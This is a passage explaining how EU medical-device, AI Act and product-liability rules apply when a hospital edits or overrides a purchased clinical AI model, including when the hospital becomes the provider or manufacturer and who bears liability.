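European law is clearer, and part of it already applies. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that redraws a purchased model's asthma curve would probably be making such a modification, because the manufacturer submitted evidence for the unedited model. Hospitals that make devices for their own patients are exempt from many of the regulation's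 requirements if they meet certain conditions, which include having a quality management system and justifying why no equivalent product on the market would do. An edited model might qualify for this exemption, but the hospital would have to document why.

The EU's AI Act adds a similar rule. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI system is normally a "deployer", which must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The hospital becomes a "provider" if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a lower-risk system so that the system becomes high-risk. It then takes on the maker's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system complies with the Act.

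A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Retuning an insurer's mortality forecast to decide who gets a bed would change its purpose. Deleting the asthma term from an admission model would not change its purpose, but it could affect the accuracy the provider declared. After a substantial modification, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, though it generally still has to cooperate and supply information.

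The Act treats overrides differently. Its article on human oversight requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse an output. A doctor who admits a patient against the model's recommendation is exercising the oversight the Act provides for, but the article does not give anyone permission to change the model itself.

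These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list, so a model that helps an emergency department decide on admission might fall under the earlier date.

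A hospital can deal with a flaw in a purchased model in two ways without becoming the model's maker. It can ask the vendor to make the edit, or to include local edits within set limits in the vendor's original assessment. The vendor then keeps the maker's duties and can warn other customers whose models have the same curve. Alternatively, the hospital can leave the model alone and adopt an openly stated rule about which patients with asthma to admit. This changes the hospital's policy rather than the product, provided the rule doesn't conflict with the instructions for use.

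The choice also affects who pays when a patient is injured. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer. If a hospital did this, an injured patient would have to prove that the edited model was defective and caused the harm, but not that the hospital had been careless.
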